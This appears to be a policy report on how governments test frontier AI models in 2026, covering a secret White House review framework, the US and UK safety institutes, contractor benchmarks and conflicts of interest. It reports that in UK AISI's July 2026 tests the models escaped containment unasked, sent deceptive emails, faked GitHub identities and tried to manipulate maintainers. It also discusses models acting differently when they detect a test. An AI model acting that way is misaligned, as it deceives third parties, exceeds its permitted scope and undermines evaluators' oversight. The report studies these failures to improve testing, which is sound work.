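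Under the last clause of section 3, officials cannot use the section as authority to impose a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause limits only what they can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department, for instance, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The review is therefore voluntary in law, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer who felt pressed into a review could not sue based on the order alone.

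### The framework of August 2026

The departments finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the companies had commented on an early draft but had not seen the final version.

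Officials presented the framework to invited companies at the White House that day, and the companies agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting and spoke to reporters anonymously.

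According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term, so it's unclear how the framework fits with the order. National security risks could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark leaves out. The order also makes no exception for models whose parameters anyone can download, whereas the framework is described as covering closed-source models.

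The government would store the models it reviews in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Various officials would carry out the review, rather than one office. Axios writes that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment, which governments otherwise know very little about. But the phrase might instead refer to government staff.

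Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since a developer can change a model a great deal in the last months of training. But it also means that the government finds problems late, when the company has announced a date, customers are waiting and a serious fix would be expensive. A government with enough staff could also test an earlier version, which would leave more time for repairs.

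The exclusion of open-weight models has divided opinion. It spares their developers a review, which could help smaller companies catch up, but some of these companies fear that customers will prefer closed models with what looks like government approval. Nolan also points out that it leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Few Chinese developers would probably have joined a voluntary American review anyway, and CAISI can test their open models after release. The exclusion of American open-weight models may matter more, because developers can keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading only before they release it.

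### Why the framework is secret

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. It doesn't require anyone to publish the framework either, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes. The closest thing to an official explanation is a White House official's comment to Axios that the administration does not share everything unclassified with the whole world. There may be better reasons to withhold the framework. For example, a full description of how the government stores unreleased models would help someone steal one. But this would justify removing only a few pages, and it is hard to see why they should include the definition of a covered model.

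Secrecy could weaken the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that industry figures worry companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about. At the briefing, officials told the invited companies that they would keep the framework private and planned a public event to promote it.

People who disagree about most of AI policy have criticised the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a "rulebook" for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration's approach is becoming more burdensome than its predecessor's, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bill to give a civilian-led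 body oversight of frontier AI, argued that the work belongs in an agency that people can see and question. By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received.

The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and seems not to have released it since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so a company could choose not to mention a review that went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process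 "productive".

### What the tests have found

UK AISI has been more open about its results, including some that embarrassed it. In July 2026, it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the main classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous cyber activity. They intended the models to work within a test environment, but the models also targeted real people and organisations.

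UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions of this kind, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They also tried to manipulate people who maintain software projects there. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they were not independent incidents. For example, creating a fake account might count as one action and each message sent from it as another. The split of 17 to two is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 is much more prone to this than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many times each model ran, for how long and on which tasks. The evaluation does establish that both models could do these things and did so without anybody asking.

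The institute's researchers don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. They have started building new network controls and a system that monitors tests in real time. The institute's own precautions also failed in the July tests. Developers have made similar mistakes, but an institute that asks for models without their safeguards takes on some of the developer's responsibility for containing them.

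The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did, according to Transformer. Listing a vulnerability in a system card puts some pressure on the developer to fix it, since customers and competitors can read the card.

CAISI may find more than the developers' cards show. Developers choose what goes into the cards, and a flaw that CAISI found in a classified test might never appear in one. CAISI also has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI. But its British counterpart, UK AISI, has more than three times the staff. UK AISI's funding, equivalent to about $80 million to $90 million, is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The estimates differ mostly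 because the Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

### What a test can miss

Even a well-funded institute can run only a limited number of tests before a release, so it can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand runs, independently of other runs, a team that runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). After 100 clean runs, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would produce 100 clean runs about one time in twenty. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million customer runs a day would include about a thousand dangerous ones.

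More test runs would help, but long agent tasks can take hours each, and someone has to study what happened in them. Testers therefore look for bad behaviour where they think it is most likely. The developer's internal documents are valuable partly because a developer that has already seen a model misbehave can tell the institute where to look.

A model may also behave differently in a test because it detects signs that it is being tested. A practice network, for example, may have machines with implausible names, no ordinary traffic and a conveniently placed weakness. A model that detects these signs might be more careful than it would be with a customer, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also be less careful if it treats everything as part of an exercise, and testers would then overestimate the danger.

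Testers can make the environment more realistic, for example by giving the model internet access, but this can be dangerous. In UK AISI's July evaluations, internet access gave the models a way to reach real people. An institute can instead compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the developer's logs of ordinary use, but only after the model is in use and only if the developer shares the logs.

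All of this assumes the institute gets the model. UK AISI had an established relationship with Anthropic but still missed the launch of Mythos 5.1, and the American framework has made its access more uncertain. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not answer.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI played a marginal role in the biggest American decisions about AI models in 2026. Chris Fall, its director at the time, received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on what followed. The Commerce Department formally decided to block Mythos and Fable, but the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including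 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. CAISI also played a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

In April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The centre had no permanent leader after Fall left in July. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

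The centre reports informally to a White House office, and critics fear that officials could alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. President Trump has put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter that the executive can decide in secret. Consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would then get less attention.

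The decisions about Mythos lend some support to the other reading, that closeness to the president would bring prominence and money. The White House was deciding what happened to frontier models anyway, and CAISI's distance from it protected the centre's independence but left its results largely unused. An official who reports to the White House has a better chance of getting test results to the people who will act on them.

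There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The halt in publishing came in June, months before the Associated Press described the new arrangement as recent, so the arrangement is unlikely to have caused it. Still, each makes the other worse. If CAISSI still published its assessments, outside researchers could compare them with their own results and with the system cards, and might notice if the centre had left out something awkward. Without publication, nobody outside government can tell whether the critics are right, and the centre's staff cannot easily rebut them. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

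Congress could give the centre more protection. In July 2026 a House committee was considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's responsibilities into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that these changes would let CAISI do roughly what it already does, "a little bit better". The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

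### Voluntary access or compulsion

Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, and there is a reasonable case for keeping access voluntary. Besides a copy of the model, testers need engineers who will explain how it works, get an unsafeguarded version running and point out where the company's own tests went badly. It is difficult to write a law that requires this kind of help as well as access, and a company that expects its answers to lead to penalties will have its lawyers check them first. Voluntary agreements are also easier to change. NIST says it drafted the May agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, whereas a statute that listed the tests could be out of date within a year.

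If every developer needed government approval before releasing a model, officials could delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety. This risk is plausible, given that the White House has reportedly removed a director partly because of his connection with one developer.

UK AISI's record partly supports the voluntary approach. It has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, yet it has found flaws that developers have publicly acknowledged. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and has close links to the prime minister's office, where its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises on AI. Much of CAISI's weakness therefore seems to come from a lack of money, staff and influence, which compulsory access would not provide.

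A developer can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. A company with a safe model and a good relationship with the government has good reason to agree to a test, but one that suspects its model will do badly, or is racing a competitor to release, has reasons to refuse. Governments would most like to know about these latter cases. Altman told Axios that close engagement with the institutes would become more important as models grew more capable, according to CBS News, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. OpenAI's backing is useful, but the company could withdraw it.

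A narrower legal duty could meet some of the objections on both sides. The law could require developers to tell an institute about each new frontier model and make it available for testing for a fixed period, without letting the institute delay or block the release. This would not make a company's engineers willing to help, and it would send more models to a centre that already has to test them on $10 million a year.

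## Contractors who build and run tests for governments

An institute with $10 million a year cannot employ an expert on every danger an AI model might pose. A test of chemical weapons knowledge, for example, needs chemists who know which procedures are dangerous, people who can write questions that separate a strong model from a weak one, and engineers to run the questions on dozens of models. Governments hire contractors for some of this work. The contractor then knows more about the test than the government does, so outsourcing can create a new information gap while it narrows the one between governments and AI companies.

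### Why institutes buy in expertise

Pay is an obvious reason, since the ordinary US federal salary scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. If a technical employee costs an institute $300,000 a year, including pension, office and support, CAISI's whole allocation would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computers. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for about 270 people at the same cost.

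Contractors can be far bigger than the institutes they work with. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers and builds tests of AI models, had revenue of $870 million in 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Verdict. That is 87 times what CAISSI receives in a year.

Some specialists are also scarce. An institute may need an expert on nerve agents for only a few weeks a year, and a contractor can share that person among several clients. Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI safety institute, and its essay *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) mentions similar work with the UK and other governments. Sharing a supplier saves money, but a flaw in one company's method could mislead several governments at once.

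Tests that use classified information need people with security clearance, and the background checks can take months. A contractor that already has cleared staff and secure rooms can start sooner.

Computing power can cost more than people expect, especially when testing agents. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, testers run each one ten times, and each run costs $20. Testing one model would cost $40,000, and testing 30 would cost $1.2 million, or 12% of CAISSI's yearly allocation.

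Contractors also promise speed. Scale AI argued in 2025 that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which it called "costly and time-consuming". In its 2026 essay, it said that the United States should be able to assess a new Chinese model within days but currently can't. Scale sells the service it recommends, so these arguments need evidence from its record.

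Governments can build and run tests themselves if they fund the work. The Associated Press gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and publishes them. UK AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. NIST has also kept some test-building in-house. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 the agency unveiled a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

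### Legal forms

The legal form of an arrangement affects who pays for a test and what the government can do with the results. The table shows the usual terms under US federal rules, though individual agreements vary.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may publish | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | The government | Depends on the contract; standard terms give the government broad rights to the data | Both sides, unless the contract restricts the contractor | Procurement rules cover the company's other business interests |
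| CRADA | Each side bears its own costs; the company may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory cannot pay the company | The agreement divides them; the government normally keeps a licence to use inventions | The agreement decides; some results can stay confidential for up to five years | Conduct rules for federal staff; procurement rules do not apply automatically |
| Grant | The government | The recipient, with a licence for the government | Usually the recipient | The recipient must disclose conflicts to the funding agency |
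| National laboratory or federally funded research centre | The government, under a long-term agreement | Depends on the operating contract; the government has broad rights | The laboratory, often after a government review | The centre must be free of organisational conflicts and open its affairs to its sponsor |
| Consortium membership | Members usually bear their own costs | The membership agreement decides | Usually the agency, for joint work | The membership agreement; members may include companies under test |
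| Secondment | The agency, the home employer or both | Usually the government, for official work | The agency decides | Ethics law generally keeps staff off matters that affect their home employer's finances |

A CRADA is attractive to an institute with little money because the company covers its own costs, but it provides weaker protection against conflicts of interest than a service contract. Before awarding a contract, US procurement officials must check for significant conflicts, such as when a company would judge an affiliate's work, write rules that favour itself, or gain an unfair advantage from confidential information. They must then avoid the conflict, reduce it or formally waive the rule. The law on CRADAs requires agencies to review the conduct standards for their own staff, including former employees who come back to negotiate agreements. It has no equivalent rules for the company's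 business interests, so the institute has to write its own into the agreement.

British procurement law requires public bodies to identify conflicts of interest and to exclude a supplier if they cannot otherwise remove its unfair advantage. The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for outside evaluators. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Unlike an institute's contractors, these experts can work under the Commission's legal power to evaluate a model without the developer's consent.

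### The DualChem benchmark

In February 2025, FedScoop reported that the US AI Safety Institute had selected Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The arrangement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The two organisations would develop tests jointly, and developers of any size could have Scale run the tests on their models.

Under the plan Scale announced, each developer would choose whether to share its test results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. A developer could keep a worrying result from the government, and the institute might not know the test had happened. Scale's 2026 essay describes a better arrangement, in which evaluators deliver their findings to the government.

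The 2025 announcement suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but the first benchmark was about chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the company had asked the government which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Who chooses matters because a contractor that picks its own subject may test whatever it finds easiest to measure.

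Scale released the benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement. The institute was renamed and given a new purpose during that time, and it isn't clear how long the work itself took. Even so, 20 months is slow for a field where developers release new models within weeks of each other, and it weakens the argument that outsourcing is fast.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures and managing chemical information. Experts curated them, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Many models refuse those, but someone planning an attack could ask for the same knowledge in neutral terms. DualChem therefore uses realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, the project's research lead at Scale,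 gives the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. If the 600 questions are a random sample of all the questions Scale might have asked, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The best models are therefore clearly better than the typical one, but a gap of two or three points between two models could be due to chance.

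The models often judged a question's danger differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Sehwag's team did not find the relationship researchers would expect, in which models refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and answer those with low risk and high benefit.

This is probably the most useful finding for developers, because it separates two faults that need different fixes. A model that fails to recognise a dangerous question needs better examples of danger, while one that recognises the danger and answers anyway needs training that connects its assessment to its response.

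The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, which researchers call uplift, but the scores measure only the accuracy of the models' answers. Measuring uplift directly would require giving novices the same task with and without a model, then comparing how well they did. An official can't judge how dangerous a model is from a score of 67% alone, because the danger also depends on how people use the answers. A model that is right half the time might be of little use to someone who can't tell the good answers from the bad, but it might help a great deal if the person can ask follow-up questions and check the results.

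Fenkell says that models learn widely distributed tests, so Scale kept the questions secret to keep the results trustworthy. Suppose a model can answer half of the 600 questions unaided, but 60 of them leak into its training data and it memorises the answers. It will get those 60 right and about half of the remaining 540, scoring about 55% instead of 50% without being any better at chemistry.

Because the questions are secret, outside chemists can't check whether they are sensible or whether the official answers are correct. The published figures are Scale's own. The questions are also hard to keep secret during testing. To test a closed model through its developer's ordinary interface, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where they may remain in the logs unless an agreement forbids it. The developer wouldn't receive the official answers, but it could have its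 own chemists write some.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones. DualChem can still measure improvement, since even the best models miss about a third of the questions. But CAISSI will need harder questions as models improve, and it will depend on Scale for them unless its own staff learn to write them.

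Fenkell calls DualChem "another tool" for assessing AI risk and says the government must analyse the report and make the policy decisions. It is unclear from the public account whether CAISSI has the full set of questions and answers, which would let it test new models on its own, check Scale's marking and share the test with another agency. If it has only the report, it has a record of how about 30 models performed in 2026 and would have to go back to Scale to test another.

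### Meta's stake in Scale

Four months after Scale and the institute announced their partnership, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale without voting rights (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*). Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and now also chairs Scale's board. Meta is also a Scale customer. CAISSI's test of chemical risk therefore comes from a company almost half owned by a developer of AI models.

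Meta's stake in Scale carries no voting rights, which limits its formal control, but Meta still profits if Scale does well, and Wang has duties to both companies. There is no public evidence that Meta has seen the DualChem questions or influenced the results. Neither FedScoop's report on the benchmark nor Scale's 2026 essay on independent evaluation mentions the stake. FedScoop also doesn't name the models Scale tested, so readers can't compare any Meta model with its rivals.

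A conflict like this could distort a test. If Meta obtained the questions, it could train its model to refuse those 600 questions and little else, and the model would look safer than it is. Scale could also choose questions that favour Meta. Replacing 30 questions that Meta's model handles badly with 30 that it handles well would improve its result by five percentage points, and each new question might look reasonable.

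Tests could leak by accident. Scale sells training data to developers, and its customers may want chemistry data written by the same kind of expert who writes a chemistry test. If one expert wrote both, a customer's training data could closely resemble the test. To prevent this, Scale would have to keep the two groups of experts apart or compare the training data with the test before selling it.

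Rival developers also have to consider what Scale might learn about them. When Meta announced its investment, Scale said it would remain an independent business, though with closer commercial ties to Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. It had spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for Scale's data work in 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer first indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days Fortune reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. The same report described concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' development work.

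These contracts were for training data, and the timing doesn't prove that Meta's investment was the only reason OpenAI left. They still matter for testing, because a developer that won't send Scale its data requests has even more reason to withhold an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. CAISI could be left with a contractor that can test products already on sale but not the models the government knows least about.

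Scale would have conflicts of interest even without its ties to Meta. It claims on its page *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* to serve 90% of the world's leading builders of generative AI models, and a company that depends on developers for income has a reason not to embarrass them. Scale also earns far more from other parts of the US government than CAISSI could pay. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded it a $500 million contract for data analysis and decision support, 50 times CAISSI's yearly allocation (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*). If the administration wanted a finding kept quiet, Scale would have a lot to lose by publicising it.

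### Staff who change sides

Staff move between institutes, contractors and developers because few people have the right skills. Christina Knight, formerly a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, was leading work on safety and evaluations at Scale AI by June 2025 (Frazier, Knight and Patja 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). Scale AI appointed Francis deSouza, who came from a senior job at Google Cloud, as chief executive (Scale AI 2026). Nothing suggests that either acted improperly.

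People who move between governments, contractors and AI companies take knowledge with them. A former official can explain to a contractor what evidence a minister needs, and a former developer can tell an institute where a company is likely to keep its most revealing results. But officials who hope to work for a company later may go easy on it now, even without an explicit bargain. An official who approves a weak test may never know how much the prospect of a job influenced the decision. Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, could begin this way even in an institute with no power to regulate.

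US law deals with the clearest conflicts of interest. Officials generally can't work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they can never represent a new employer before the government on a specific contract or agreement that they handled personally and substantially. The law does much less to restrict the use of general knowledge. A former official can usually tell new colleagues how an institute designs its tests, which may be enough for them to prepare a model for those tests.

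Secondment lets an institute borrow an expert from another organisation, but the expert expects to return to that organisation and may favour it. The main American law on temporary exchanges lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit bodies, but not from ordinary companies. This avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but it also excludes many of the people who have worked on the newest models.

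### The loss of in-house skill

Scale says that in the partnership it builds the benchmarks and does the technical testing, while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. This division of labour is sensible for one project, but over many projects the government's staff could lose the practical knowledge they need to interpret the results.

Suppose a contractor reports that a model answered only half of the chemistry questions on a test correctly. The model may be weak at chemistry, or the testers may have worded the questions badly, given it too little time or used a poor answer key. People learn to look for these problems by building benchmarks. Someone who has only read reports may accept the score, and may be unable to judge whether the next contract is worth its price.

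The institute then depends on its supplier. If Scale holds the questions, the software and the experience of running them, a competitor would have to start again, and CAISSI could no longer compare new models with the 30 or so Scale has already tested. Fenkell has said Scale could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, providing a "governmentwide testing capacity". That would fill an urgent gap, but Scale would own much of the capacity.

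The companies being tested are also hiring their own outside evaluators, with encouragement from the White House. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked in the Associated Press's story what role that leaves for government testing. A plausible answer is that the government should check those evaluators' work, which takes fewer people than building every test but requires just as much skill.

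### Safeguards

An institute can do some of this checking with little work. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 600 official answers are wrong. If the institute's own chemists check the answers to 60 questions chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, and the institute can then demand a wider review. The institute needs the full set of questions to draw from, because a sample chosen by the contractor could leave out the doubtful ones.

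With the full set of questions, CAISSI could also have a national laboratory rerun DualChem without Scale's involvement and see whether the scores match. It could also keep a second group of questions that Scale's staff have never seen. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on equally difficult ones from the government, officials would have reason to suspect a leak. These checks would cost more and could delay a result, so an institute might reserve them for tests that could change a decision.

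Meta's purchase shows why agreements also need to cover changes of ownership. An institute could require its partner to report any new investor that develops AI models, and could reserve the right to end the agreement and keep the test. It could also bar anyone who works for a developer, including the chair of the contractor's board, from decisions about the test. The rule would have to cover appointments and budgets specifically, since Wang could influence Scale through them without seeing a test question.

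A contract should also say who is responsible if a model gets out of its test environment. UK AISI's tests in July 2026 reached real people and organisations, and a contractor could make the same mistake with less government supervision. The institute would need the contract to set a short deadline for reporting the problem, give it the right to see the logs, and say who warns the victims. Without these terms, the contractor would have to choose between telling its government client promptly and protecting its relationship with the developer.

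The more ambitious remedy is for governments to stop relying on companies that sell to developers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded research centres would move towards this. Such a centre would depend on government money, which would protect it from pressure by Meta but not by a White House that disliked its findings. A right to publish a summary without prior political approval would help with that.

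There is little direct evidence on how well any of these safeguards work for AI testing. The reaction to Meta's investment in Scale gives some evidence about the weakest one, a company's own assurance that it is independent. Scale gave that assurance, but its largest customer still planned to leave.

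## How industry practice becomes a safety standard

A government that has test results still needs a rule for judging them. If a model answers two-thirds of a set of chemistry questions correctly, as the best models did on DualChem, someone has to decide whether it is safe to release and which safeguards would be enough. Developers wrote the first detailed rules of this kind for frontier models and applied them to themselves. About two years later, European officials and California lawmakers had put much of the same material into rules with legal weight.

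### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard is a document in which experts or organisations agree on how to make, test or manage something. There are standards for paper sizes, electrical plugs and bicycle helmets. Most are voluntary, so a company can ignore one without breaking the law.

An industry standard gains legal effect when a law refers to it. Lawmakers can order companies to follow the standard, or leave it voluntary and reward the companies that do. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. In Texas, a company that breaks the state's AI law has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance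 on generative AI.

A law can also refer to what companies usually do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety plans. These developers must therefore address common practice even if no standards body has approved it.

These references give a good deal of power to whoever drafts the standard. Legislators tend to write general requirements, for example that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose. A committee then decides how to measure accuracy, and a company can usually satisfy the law by following the committee's standard.

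### From draft to revision at NIST

NIST, which cannot order companies to follow its guidance, usually writes it by publishing a request for information, holding workshops, issuing a draft, collecting written comments and revising. Companies can contribute at each step. In reply to a request, they describe what they already do, which may be the only working example officials have. At workshops, their engineers explain which proposals would be hard to carry out. Members of NIST's AI consortium can work with its staff for months. Companies may also try out a draft on their own systems and report what went wrong. These trials are valuable, but usually only the company sees them, so NIST has to take its word about the cost.

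In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advised developers on how to stop people using their models to make weapons or attack computer networks. It had seven objectives, including measuring the risk of misuse, protecting the model from theft and managing the risk before release. Leading developers already had policies on most of these.

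Dozens of companies, universities and civil society groups commented, and a second draft followed in January 2025. It added advice for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain, along with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Developers of open models and many academic researchers favoured this idea.

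Marginal risk is a reasonable thing to measure, since a model that only repeats a library textbook adds little danger. But the result depends on what the model is compared with. If a novice has a 2% chance of making a weapon with a search engine, 3% with a rival's model and 4% with the new one, the new model adds two percentage points over the search engine but only one over the rival's model. If every developer compares its model with the latest one on the market, each release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing.

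It is hard to tell from the two drafts whether companies weakened the guidance or corrected it. The second draft was more practical for open-model developers and also gave them more room to argue that their models were safe. Five days after it appeared, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidelines.

### The European committee

The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. They gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send delegates and nominate experts, many of whom work for companies. Small working groups write the text, the national bodies collect comments in their own countries, and the working groups revise the text. The national bodies then vote, and the Commission decides whether to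 list the resulting standard.

JTC 21's standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They don't cover general-purpose models, which have had a separate Code of Practice since 2025.

Under a 2022 change to EU law, only delegates of the national bodies may decide whether to accept a request from the Commission and adopt the resulting standard. This keeps companies from voting directly, but their employees can still write the drafts. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which a small charity probably cannot do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews, reports similar concerns about standards bodies in general. One interviewee thought too many industry members could help companies capture a standard. Another suspected some companies of deliberately delaying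 the work, though nobody else raised this.

### From company policies to law

The clearest example of company practice becoming law is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels of danger, with stronger safeguards at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. It rated models from low to critical and allowed release only if the rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

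Some of these ideas came from outside the companies. ARC Evals, a non-profit tester now called METR, had promoted the general approach. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, answered a White House request for information with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023). The Centre wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, and let the results determine whether and how to deploy a model. It also suggested that the government adapt NIST's general AI risk framework for frontier developers. The companies turned such proposals into working procedures, and in doing so they chose the details.

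In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A few American and British laboratories had already done this by choice, and now companies elsewhere, including Samsung, Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, were expected to do the same. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

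The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 made companies' safety frameworks more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify those criteria to the AI Office and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

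SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no thresholds of its own, and it allows a developer to release a model that exceeds the developer's thresholds if the framework permits the release. SB 53 and the Code also impose reporting duties on developers.

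| Step | Who sets the thresholds | What happens if safeguards fall short | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from September 2023 | The company | The company follows its own policy, for example by pausing | Nobody outside the company |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company | The company has promised not to develop or deploy the model | Nobody |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | The signatory must not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The AI Office, using its powers under the AI Act |
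| SB 53, September 2025 | The company | Whatever the company's published framework provides | California's attorney general |

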